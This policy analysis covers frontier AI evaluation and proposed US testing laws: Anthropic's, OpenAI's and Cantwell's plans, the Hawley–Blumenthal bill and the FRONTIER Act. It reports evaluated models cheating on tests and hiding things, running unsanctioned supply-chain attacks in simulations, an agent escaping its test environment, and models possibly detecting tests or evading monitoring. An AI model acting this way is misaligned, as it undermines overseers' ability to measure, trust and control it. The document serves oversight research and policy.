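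Cheating makes even tasks with checkable results harder to score. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests or broke the rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
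|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. UK AISI also encountered cheating, and according to The Decoder, every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. More capable models did not clearly cheat more, and the institute thought cheating depended a lot on how developers had trained the models. A regulator that missed the cheating would overstate what a model could do, but scoring every attempt as a failure might understate it, since a model that can break into the testing software has shown some skill at hacking.

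### When a test cannot settle the question

Anthropic ran into these limits with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework dating from 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) reported in February, when it published the policy's third version, that these thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In some cases, a model had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether the model had passed it.

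Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low. But passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the result was ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

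Anthropic had some interest in reaching this conclusion, because the same announcement replaced parts of its old policy with commitments it called "more realistic". But METR has no such policy to defend, and it had the same trouble getting a definite answer about GPT-5.6 Sol. When Anthropic was unsure, it applied the stricter safeguards. A law could require the same, so that a developer unable to show that its model was below a threshold would have to treat it as above the threshold. The consequences of a weak test would then fall on the developer, which has the most control over how good the test is. Some harmless models would also get strict safeguards, and scientists would probably meet more refusals.

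### Faults that outside testers have found

Despite these limits, outside testing has led developers to fix serious faults. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before its release. SecureBio had access to several versions, including one with the biological filters switched off, which left only the model's own training to make it refuse.

One of SecureBio's tests asks a model to help get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request with the filters off, but GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. OpenAI released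 the model on 17 November.

The 2.1 per cent figure makes the fault look more dangerous than it was. With the filters on, the model refused every request throughout, so an ordinary customer would not have got this help. But attackers sometimes find ways around filters, and developers switch them off for some trusted customers. The model could also have revealed a lot, since it scored about 61 per cent on a virology test on which experts score 21.6 per cent.

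SecureBio found the fault only because OpenAI let it test the model without the filters. A tester limited to the commercial version would have seen only refusals and might reasonably have reported no problems. This is a good argument for requiring such access by law. It is less certain that the fault was fixed. The updated version passed the same test that had exposed the fault, but a new method of attack might still work.

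Government testers have had similar successes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the product was already on the market. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to fixes.

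Finding a fault before release does not guarantee that the developer will fix it. UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, would go on to attack systems outside it. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the model creating fake identities to plant malicious code in software that other people would install. The model made such attacks in 29.2 per cent of simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). It also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

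The institute had switched off filters meant to block such activity, so the figure is not a forecast of what customers would see. Filters restrain the tendency but don't remove it from the model. Mowshowitz notes that UK AISI found misaligned behavior in GPT-6.2 Astra as well. A testing requirement would have produced this finding, but only a further requirement to fix the fault or justify releasing the model with it would have obliged OpenAI to act.

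Successes like SecureBio's also don't reveal how many faults testers miss. A regulator could get a rough idea by having two teams work separately. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the second team has rediscovered half of what the first one found. If the second team also found about half of all the faults that exist, its 15 are half of the total, which is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

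Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method works only if the teams search independently. If both start from the same published attacks, their findings will overlap more, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

### What could a legal pass mark mean?

Under the simplest pass mark, a model could go on sale only if it showed no failures in 3,000 attacks. A model that fails on 0.1 per cent of attacks would then have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, as the law intends. But a model with half that failure rate, 0.05 per cent, would pass only 22 per cent of the time, so the rule would keep most of the acceptable models off the market.

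A longer test separates the two models much better. With 30,000 attacks and a limit of 21 failures, the worse model passes about 5 per cent of the time and the better one about 95 per cent. A legislature that wants a strict and fair pass mark therefore has to pay for a large test, or make developers pay.

Retakes would undermine either version. A developer that submitted ten slightly different copies of the worse model would have a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one through without any real improvement. The law would have to count every attempt, including the developer's private attempts at the same questions.

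Passing even a well-designed red-teaming test would show only that one version of the model resisted a known set of attacks at a stated rate on a certain date. That result is useful for judging safeguards, because testers can count refusals. It is much less useful for judging dangerous abilities, given what Anthropic found in biology, and least useful for judging a model's general good behavior, because the model could have passed by recognizing that it was being tested.

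Failing a red-team test is stronger evidence about a model than passing one, so a law can treat the two results differently. It could list failures that automatically require the developer to fix the problem before release, such as a method of attack that works on more than 5 per cent of requests for help with a weapon. If testers found none of these failures, someone would still have to judge the remaining evidence.

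### Judging several kinds of evidence together

METR combined its tests of GPT-5's abilities with two other kinds of evidence, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, which it concluded was unlikely. It also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about factors that could have made the results misleading.

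This broader approach let METR reach a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol even though its main test, the time horizon, gave no usable number. A pass mark based on that test would have given either no answer or three different ones. Other scores that OpenAI shared, and the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so METR did not believe the model could fully automate AI research.

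METR also found the model's misbehavior somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid things fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed incidents inside the company and told METR about them. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Under a pass mark, fewer observed incidents would count as a better score.

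This reasoning is sensible but makes an uncomfortable basis for law. If visible misbehavior reassures assessors and its absence may alarm them, a developer can hardly know what evidence would count in its favor. An assessor who wanted to approve every model could use the same argument to excuse almost anything. A law that relied on such assessments should require assessors to write down in advance which findings would change their conclusion. The AI Security Institute similarly planned to define, before testing, which results would put a model over a threshold.

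A reasoned assessment also uses confidential information, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI had a contractual right to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR made no changes to its conclusions at the company's request, but it cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had a more serious version of the same problem. METR had unusually deep access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup may be a factor of two, according to Newsroom America. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.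 Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

Anthropic's policy partly solves this. The company promises risk reports every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, a public review by outside experts who see the report with few or no redactions. When it announced this in February, none of its current models required such a review. A statute could require a review for every major release and give the regulator the unredacted evidence, so that someone besides the developer and its chosen reviewer could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

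## What would a government testing agency do, and what powers would it hold?

If a regulator receives the unredacted evidence about a model, lawmakers still have to decide what the regulator may do with it. American proposals, none of which is law yet, range from an advisory agency to one that can keep a model off the market.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bipartisan Senate bill (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would have CAISI test the most capable models before release but give it no power to block their release. Eight days later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and Anthropic published the details in its Advanced AI Framework. In October,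 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed banning the sale of any covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | Hawley and Blumenthal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Cantwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
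| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "The most capable"; no figure | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, if the company earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research | Those that could cause catastrophic harm; no figure |
| Tested when? | No fixed time, but the developer must be taking part before release | Before public release, once CAISI is ready | Regularly, starting within six months of the law | Before release, with continuous testing |
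| By whom? | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | CAISI | A qualified outside evaluator, perhaps later an agency | Government and outside experts |
| What does a bad result trigger? | A report to the developer | Advice and publication | Fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use | No release |
| What appeal is there? | None specified | None specified, but CAISI cannot block anything | Fast review by a court | Undecided |

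### Which developers and dangers would the law cover?

Anthropic's two-part test exempts smaller companies. A start-up that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earned $200 million and spent $600 million on research would have no duties, although its model might be as dangerous as a larger company's. The start-up could also put the weights online for anyone to download. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

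Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no revenue test, but its compute threshold is ten times as high, so it would not cover the start-up either. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That keeps an official from quietly extending the law to small companies, but it also makes correcting an outdated threshold almost as slow as passing a new law.

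The bill's list of dangers is less carefully drafted. The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes any loss-of-control scenario, such as a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". A chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator has set a limit of 100 fits that description. Read literally, the definition would give nearly every model a probability close to 100 per cent, which would not help Congress identify the dangerous ones. The bill also counts significant erosion of "healthy labor markets" as an incident, which nobody can test in a laboratory.

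Anthropic's list covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make any of the other three worse. OpenAI's similar list adds misalignment and chemical and nuclear weapons. A short list makes better use of a small agency's time, though loss of control and automated AI research still have no accepted measure. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology makes that point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plan of the same title.

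### What could the agency do about a dangerous model?

Suppose testers find that a new model, with all its safeguards on, gives a beginner a workable plan for growing a dangerous pathogen.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department great power to obtain a model but almost none to act on what it found. The department would report any risk to the developer and could recommend ways to contain it, but the developer could still release the model the next day. The bill forbids deployment only by a company that has not taken part in the testing program or has refused to hand over what the department asked for, which may include the code, training data and weights. A company that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

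This follows from the bill's purpose of gathering evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing rules. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation.

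The bill may also contain an unstated power to block models. It doesn't define what counts as taking part in testing, and it sets no deadline for finishing a test. An official who wanted to delay a model could keep asking for more material and maintain that the company had not yet complied. The bill has no appeal clause, so the company would have to rely on general administrative law while the fines accumulated. The question is not urgent, because Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee the day it was introduced.

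Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend a fix. The developer would have to publish the finding and its response, but could release the model unchanged. Khan thinks publicity beforehand and liability afterwards are workable for most of what the plan covers, but weak against catastrophes, because a lawsuit does not undo an epidemic. OpenAI's proposed restriction on government purchasing would not help much either, because federal agencies would have to avoid only frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized evaluation, and the pathogen model would have undergone one.

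OpenAI wants several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". Its concern is reasonable, because a single agency can be wrong and a company would have no other body to turn to. But an agency could consult several testers and still make the final decision. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in leaving that decision to developers.

Anthropic's framework would let an agency act in four situations:

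1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards working.

The pathogen model falls under the fourth, provided that the evaluator found the fault. One of Anthropic's suggested limits would bar the agency from seeking remedies based on its own assessment of risk. If the evaluator missed the fault and the agency's own scientists discovered it a month later, the agency would therefore have to argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had been rushed, which might not be true. An aviation regulator that found a crack in a wing could ground the aircraft without proving that somebody else's inspection was defective.

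Legislators could leave out the limit on the agency's own judgment, which Anthropic presents as one option among several. They could also let the agency do the evaluations itself, in which case its findings would count. Another option would require the agency to sue instead of imposing remedies directly. If the danger was imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Requiring a court's approval seems a better protection than limiting the agency's judgment, because it restrains a hasty official without requiring the government to ignore what it knows.

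The company's later draft bill is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, but the framework refers to a "significant" risk, not an imminent one. That difference could decide the pathogen case, because the developer could argue that the risk was not imminent if a beginner would need eight months to carry out the model's plan. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the draft might make it legally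 harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

Cantwell's framework would keep the pathogen model off the market, since no audit could confirm that it met the standards. It would also block a model whose results were unclear, so the developer would bear the risk of ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that results could often be unclear. Much depends on the standards, which NIST would have to write and which are supposed to be "measurable". The framework has no legislative text. A committee aide told Roll Call that later negotiations would settle how to enforce it, possibly with civil or criminal penalties (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill under which NIST's AI center would develop only voluntary testing standards.

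Opinion in Congress has since moved towards a power to block AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under consideration on 4 December: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary's emergency authority would apply to "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

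If an agency can block a model, developers need a fair way to contest its decision, and Anthropic has given this the most thought. Its framework would have the agency hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standards, and would give developers a fast route to court. Secrecy could still make a decision hard to contest. The Hawley–Blumenthal program would run classified tests, so a developer might learn that its model had failed a weapons test without seeing the questions. A court can review such a case only if judges and some of the company's lawyers may see the classified material.

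### Does regulating aircraft or medicines offer a model?

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He would require technical testing and auditing, and have the government block or reverse the release of models that fall short.

The FAA certifies an aircraft's design, the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. Many of its standards are physical. A wing, for instance, has to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. For a failure that would destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than one in a billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm this by flying, because by the 3/n rule it would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers calculate it from the parts instead. If an aircraft has two separate hydraulic systems, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of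 failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. The engineers know the failure rates from bench tests and decades of service, and they know enough about the design to judge whether one event, such as a fire, could disable both systems.

Neither kind of knowledge exists for a language model. A developer might measure that refusal training fails on 1 per cent of harmful requests and that a filter also fails on 1 per cent. If the failures are unrelated, multiplying the rates gives a combined failure rate of 0.01 per cent. But a request disguised as routine maintenance may get past both safeguards, and the combined failure rate for such requests could be close to 100 per cent. Until interpretability can show why each safeguard fails, evaluators cannot rely on the multiplication that makes aircraft certification possible.

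Certification can also fail in aviation when the regulator misunderstands the design. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding new flight-control software that relied on a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, which in the United States lasted 20 months. The power to withdraw approval may matter more than the original certificate for a technology whose faults nobody understands well. An AI agency could use that power against a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not against copies that people have already downloaded.

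Medicines are a closer comparison in one important respect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for controlled trials showing that a drug works for a stated use and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but it does not require an explanation of how the drug works. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades while scientists disagreed about its mechanism. That a government can license something without understanding its internal workings weakens the case for making interpretability a condition of release. An uplift study also resembles a drug trial, since both have a control group.

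But unlike patients in a drug trial, criminals would search for ways to misuse a model. A model also acquires new tools and instructions after approval, while a drug stays the same molecule. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He considers that too slow for medicines, and it would be far too slow for AI, given how fast the time horizons METR measures are growing.

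Both regulators have far more data on failures than an AI agency would. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and their crews and mechanics report minor faults that might have caused accidents. The FDA collects reports of side effects after approval, because a trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one in 10,000. Nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted epidemics. Near misses are the only plentiful source of data, so a duty to report them is one of the most useful rules to copy. Anthropic has proposed giving developers 15 days to report a critical incident. Its definition covers stolen weights and models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, as well as actual harm.

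An agency could also adopt the staged exposure used in drug trials, where a new drug goes first to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds of patients, then to thousands. It could let a developer offer a new model to 500 vetted customers for a month, and review any problems before the model is offered to everyone else. It could also approve a model for particular uses and require new tests after a large change, as the FAA does when a manufacturer modifies an aircraft.

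*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a system modeled on the rules for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into categories. The scale would give companies and inspectors a common vocabulary. However, the nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds, which an inspector can measure. AI hazard levels would have to be based on capability tests, so they would be no more certain than those tests.

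### Could the agency keep up with new releases?

If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for 25 people, while the British institute's would pay for about 200.

If five developers each released a major model every two months, there would be 30 models a year to test. Suppose a team of six spent six weeks on each model, with four weeks for testing, in line with the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, and two for preparation and writing. Allowing for holidays, one team could test eight models a year. Four teams, or 24 people, could test all 30, leaving one person to write standards, read incident reports and deal with the intelligence agencies.

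Companies also tend to release models at around the same time, because they respond to each other. If six models arrived in the same week, the four teams would each start on one and the other two models would wait six weeks. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the legal deadline, so with a 30-day deadline both waiting models could be released untested. Companies would also have a reason to submit their models at busy times. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

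American drug law once worked the way OpenAI proposes. Under a 1938 statute, a new drug application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. By the time the company gave up in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress abolished automatic approval later that year.

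A fixed deadline protects companies from an indecisive agency, and compulsory testing without a deadline could cause long delays. A statute could keep the deadline but pause the countdown while the agency waits for the developer to provide access or answer questions. OpenAI's text excuses late evaluations caused by staffing, hardware "or other constraints", which as written could include constraints the developer created.

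The June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) included provisions on CAISI, and Khan estimates that it implied funding of roughly $100 million a year. At the same cost per head, that would pay for 250 people, enough to test the 30 models and do a good deal of other work as well. Khan expects computing power to be a smaller constraint than expert staff and secure computing environments, since running a model costs far less than training one.

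The agency may find it harder to hire staff than to get funding. People who know how to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and earn more than the government pays. OpenAI proposes giving CAISI the flexible hiring powers that Congress created for the federal semiconductor program, and bringing in industry experts for temporary tours. Khan notes that these powers make hiring faster but do not close the pay gap. An expert who expects to return to a developer in two years may also hesitate to anger it, so the agency would need rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff could return to industry.

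The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new funding, but the Energy Department's national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, already have cleared staff and secure computers. Cantwell wants the laboratories, along with experts in cybersecurity and biodefense, to lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also favors federal leadership, arguing that no state can fully match the expertise, resources and access the work requires.

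Cantwell's aide suggested a division of labor, with government experts testing whether models help with weapons and outside groups testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The agency would then not need expertise in everything. Khan goes further and doubts that the United States needs a private testing industry at this stage. Governments usually license private assessors when officials have too much work, and roughly five frontier developers do not create that much. The number of models could grow, though, and testing each one gets more expensive as its abilities improve.

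A short-staffed regulator may end up relying on the company it regulates. For years the FAA authorized Boeing employees to do much of its certification work, including on the 737 MAX. This saved public money and made use of people who knew the aircraft, but it also left the FAA dependent on Boeing to explain the software that contributed to the MAX crashes.

### What would a check at release miss?

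A test just before release comes too late to address the risks that arise while a developer is using a model internally. Thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or an agent could break out of its test environment, as an OpenAI agent did in the summer. The model may also be helping to build its successor.

The FAA and the FDA both begin oversight before a product goes on sale. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, and a drug company must submit its plans to the FDA at least 30 days before giving a new drug to the first volunteer. An AI law modeled on these systems would be weaker than they are in this respect if it applied only at release.

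Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban does not cover internal use. But the duty to take part begins earlier, because a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run. The Energy Department could therefore demand the weights of an unreleased model, test it and find it dangerous, but could not order the company to stop using the model internally.

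OpenAI would add periodic assessments by outside organizations that CAISI had certified, with internal deployments among the first subjects. It does not propose how often these should happen. Its incident-reporting rule, meanwhile, applies to incidents "involving deployed models", which might leave out an escape by a model still under test. In Anthropic's framework, the risk reports would have to cover any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones the company sells. Six months is a long time between reports, however. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of

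2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

between one report and the next. An agency reading an old report in the fifth month would know little about the models then at work inside the company.

Anthropic's plan might let the agency act on risks from a company's internal use of its models. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and the plan elsewhere refers to internal use as deployment. A company could dispute in court that "as deployed" covers internal use, so the statute should define the term.

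Others, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), have urged Senate leaders to have models tested before they enter use "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act would do this, with government evaluators working inside the companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to prohibit fully automated AI research.

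A rule about internal deployment has to define the point in a model's development at which it applies. A model passes through thousands of versions in training, and researchers try many of them within hours. A law that required a government test before any use would be impossible to obey, because testing a model involves using it. One workable starting point would be when a developer lets a model act without a person approving each step, on systems connected to the internet or to the company's own code. Until then, the developer could experiment in a sealed environment. The rule would also need to cover the security of that environment, given the summer's escape.

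The exact line matters less if examiners work on site, because they can follow a model as it develops. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give federal examiners full access to facilities and models, and notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in weapons factories. These examiners would see failed tests that never appeared in a report, and could ask for an early version of a model to compare with the finished one.

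Resident inspectors would also spend every working day with the people they were supposed to supervise. For that reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, limits how long each may stay at one site. Residents are also expensive for a small agency. Placing four at each of five developers would use 20 of the 25 staff that CAISI's present budget could support.

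Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks that models can complete could double five times in that period, to about 32 times today's length. The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. But if the resident evaluators start work only when the later measures take effect, the secretary would until then have to decide when to use that power based on what the companies choose to disclose.

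## Could licensed private evaluators or an industry-funded body do the testing?

Government testers are short of staff, so several proposals would give much of the work to private organizations. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that would make the largest AI developers hire government-licensed evaluators. That same month, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body funded by the AI industry.

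Private organizations can do useful testing, as SecureBio showed when it found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The main danger is that a developer would choose and pay its own evaluator. Experience with this arrangement in other industries suggests that licensing the evaluators is not enough protection.

### Which companies would the FRONTIER Act cover?

The bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

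| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, registration, an annual outside audit, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
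| Very large frontier developer | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The count of operations includes later training as well as the first run. A company that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

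Suppose a company spends $1.1 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's proposal would cover this company because its model is above 10²⁵ FLOP and its spending is above $1 billion a year. The company would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act because its model is below 10²⁶ FLOP, even though it has spent $3.3 billion in 36 months, over three times the minimum for the large tier. If its next model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its revenue was high enough, it would need an annual audit, but not an IVO, because its spending would be far below $10 billion.

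The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary, harmless models come to use enormous amounts of computation. But better training methods could let a company build a dangerous model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and then only Congress could extend the law to it. The Under Secretary should be able to lower the thresholds too.

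The large tier's annual audit is narrow, covering whether the company has substantially complied with its own safety framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, but a company that promises little beyond them is easy to audit and likely to pass. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

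### What would an IVO do?

An IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier favorable finding. It would assess risks from the developer's internal use of its models as well as from public release.

The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate the wording before the Under Secretary sees it. These terms would improve on those of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could publish only with OpenAI's approval.

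The standard that the IVO would apply is less satisfactory. The bill calls a developer's risk mitigation acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Imagine a model with expected benefits of $20 billion and some chance of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If the IVO values a life at $13 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the deaths count as a loss of $1.3 trillion. The model is acceptable as long as the probability of the epidemic is below

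20 / 1,300 ≈ 1.5 per cent

Most people would not accept a 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths in return for a useful product, and many of the people at risk would get little of the benefit. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes the risk is usually the one who hopes to benefit.

The calculation also requires a probability that nobody can measure well. One IVO might put the chance of an epidemic at 0.5 per cent and approve the model, and another might put it at 3 per cent and reject it, without either making an obvious mistake. Nor does expertise in testing models give an IVO any special skill in forecasting their economic benefits. A limit on the risk, whatever the benefits, would be easier to apply and harder to argue away.

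Suppose an IVO finds that a model will give a beginner a workable plan for growing a pathogen, and recommends a better filter. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is adequate, and the Under Secretary must receive both the response and the opinion within 30 days of the original report. If the developer intends to do nothing, the IVO will record that in its opinion, but the bill contains no clear duty to carry out the recommendation. The Under Secretary's licensing rules have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but Congress could fill it more reliably by adding an explicit duty to the bill.

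### What happens in an emergency?

If an IVO decides that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which is as open to dispute as the word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft bill.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Within that time the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

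The developer can apply for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, and the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. Courts could not review the provisional order in the meantime, except on constitutional grounds. They could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

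An emergency order would also apply to modified versions of the model and, unless it provided otherwise, to later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. Without this rule, a developer could retrain the model slightly and continue under a new name. The maximum penalty for violating an order would be $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. For most other violations, such as refusing an IVO access, the maximum would be $1 million a day.

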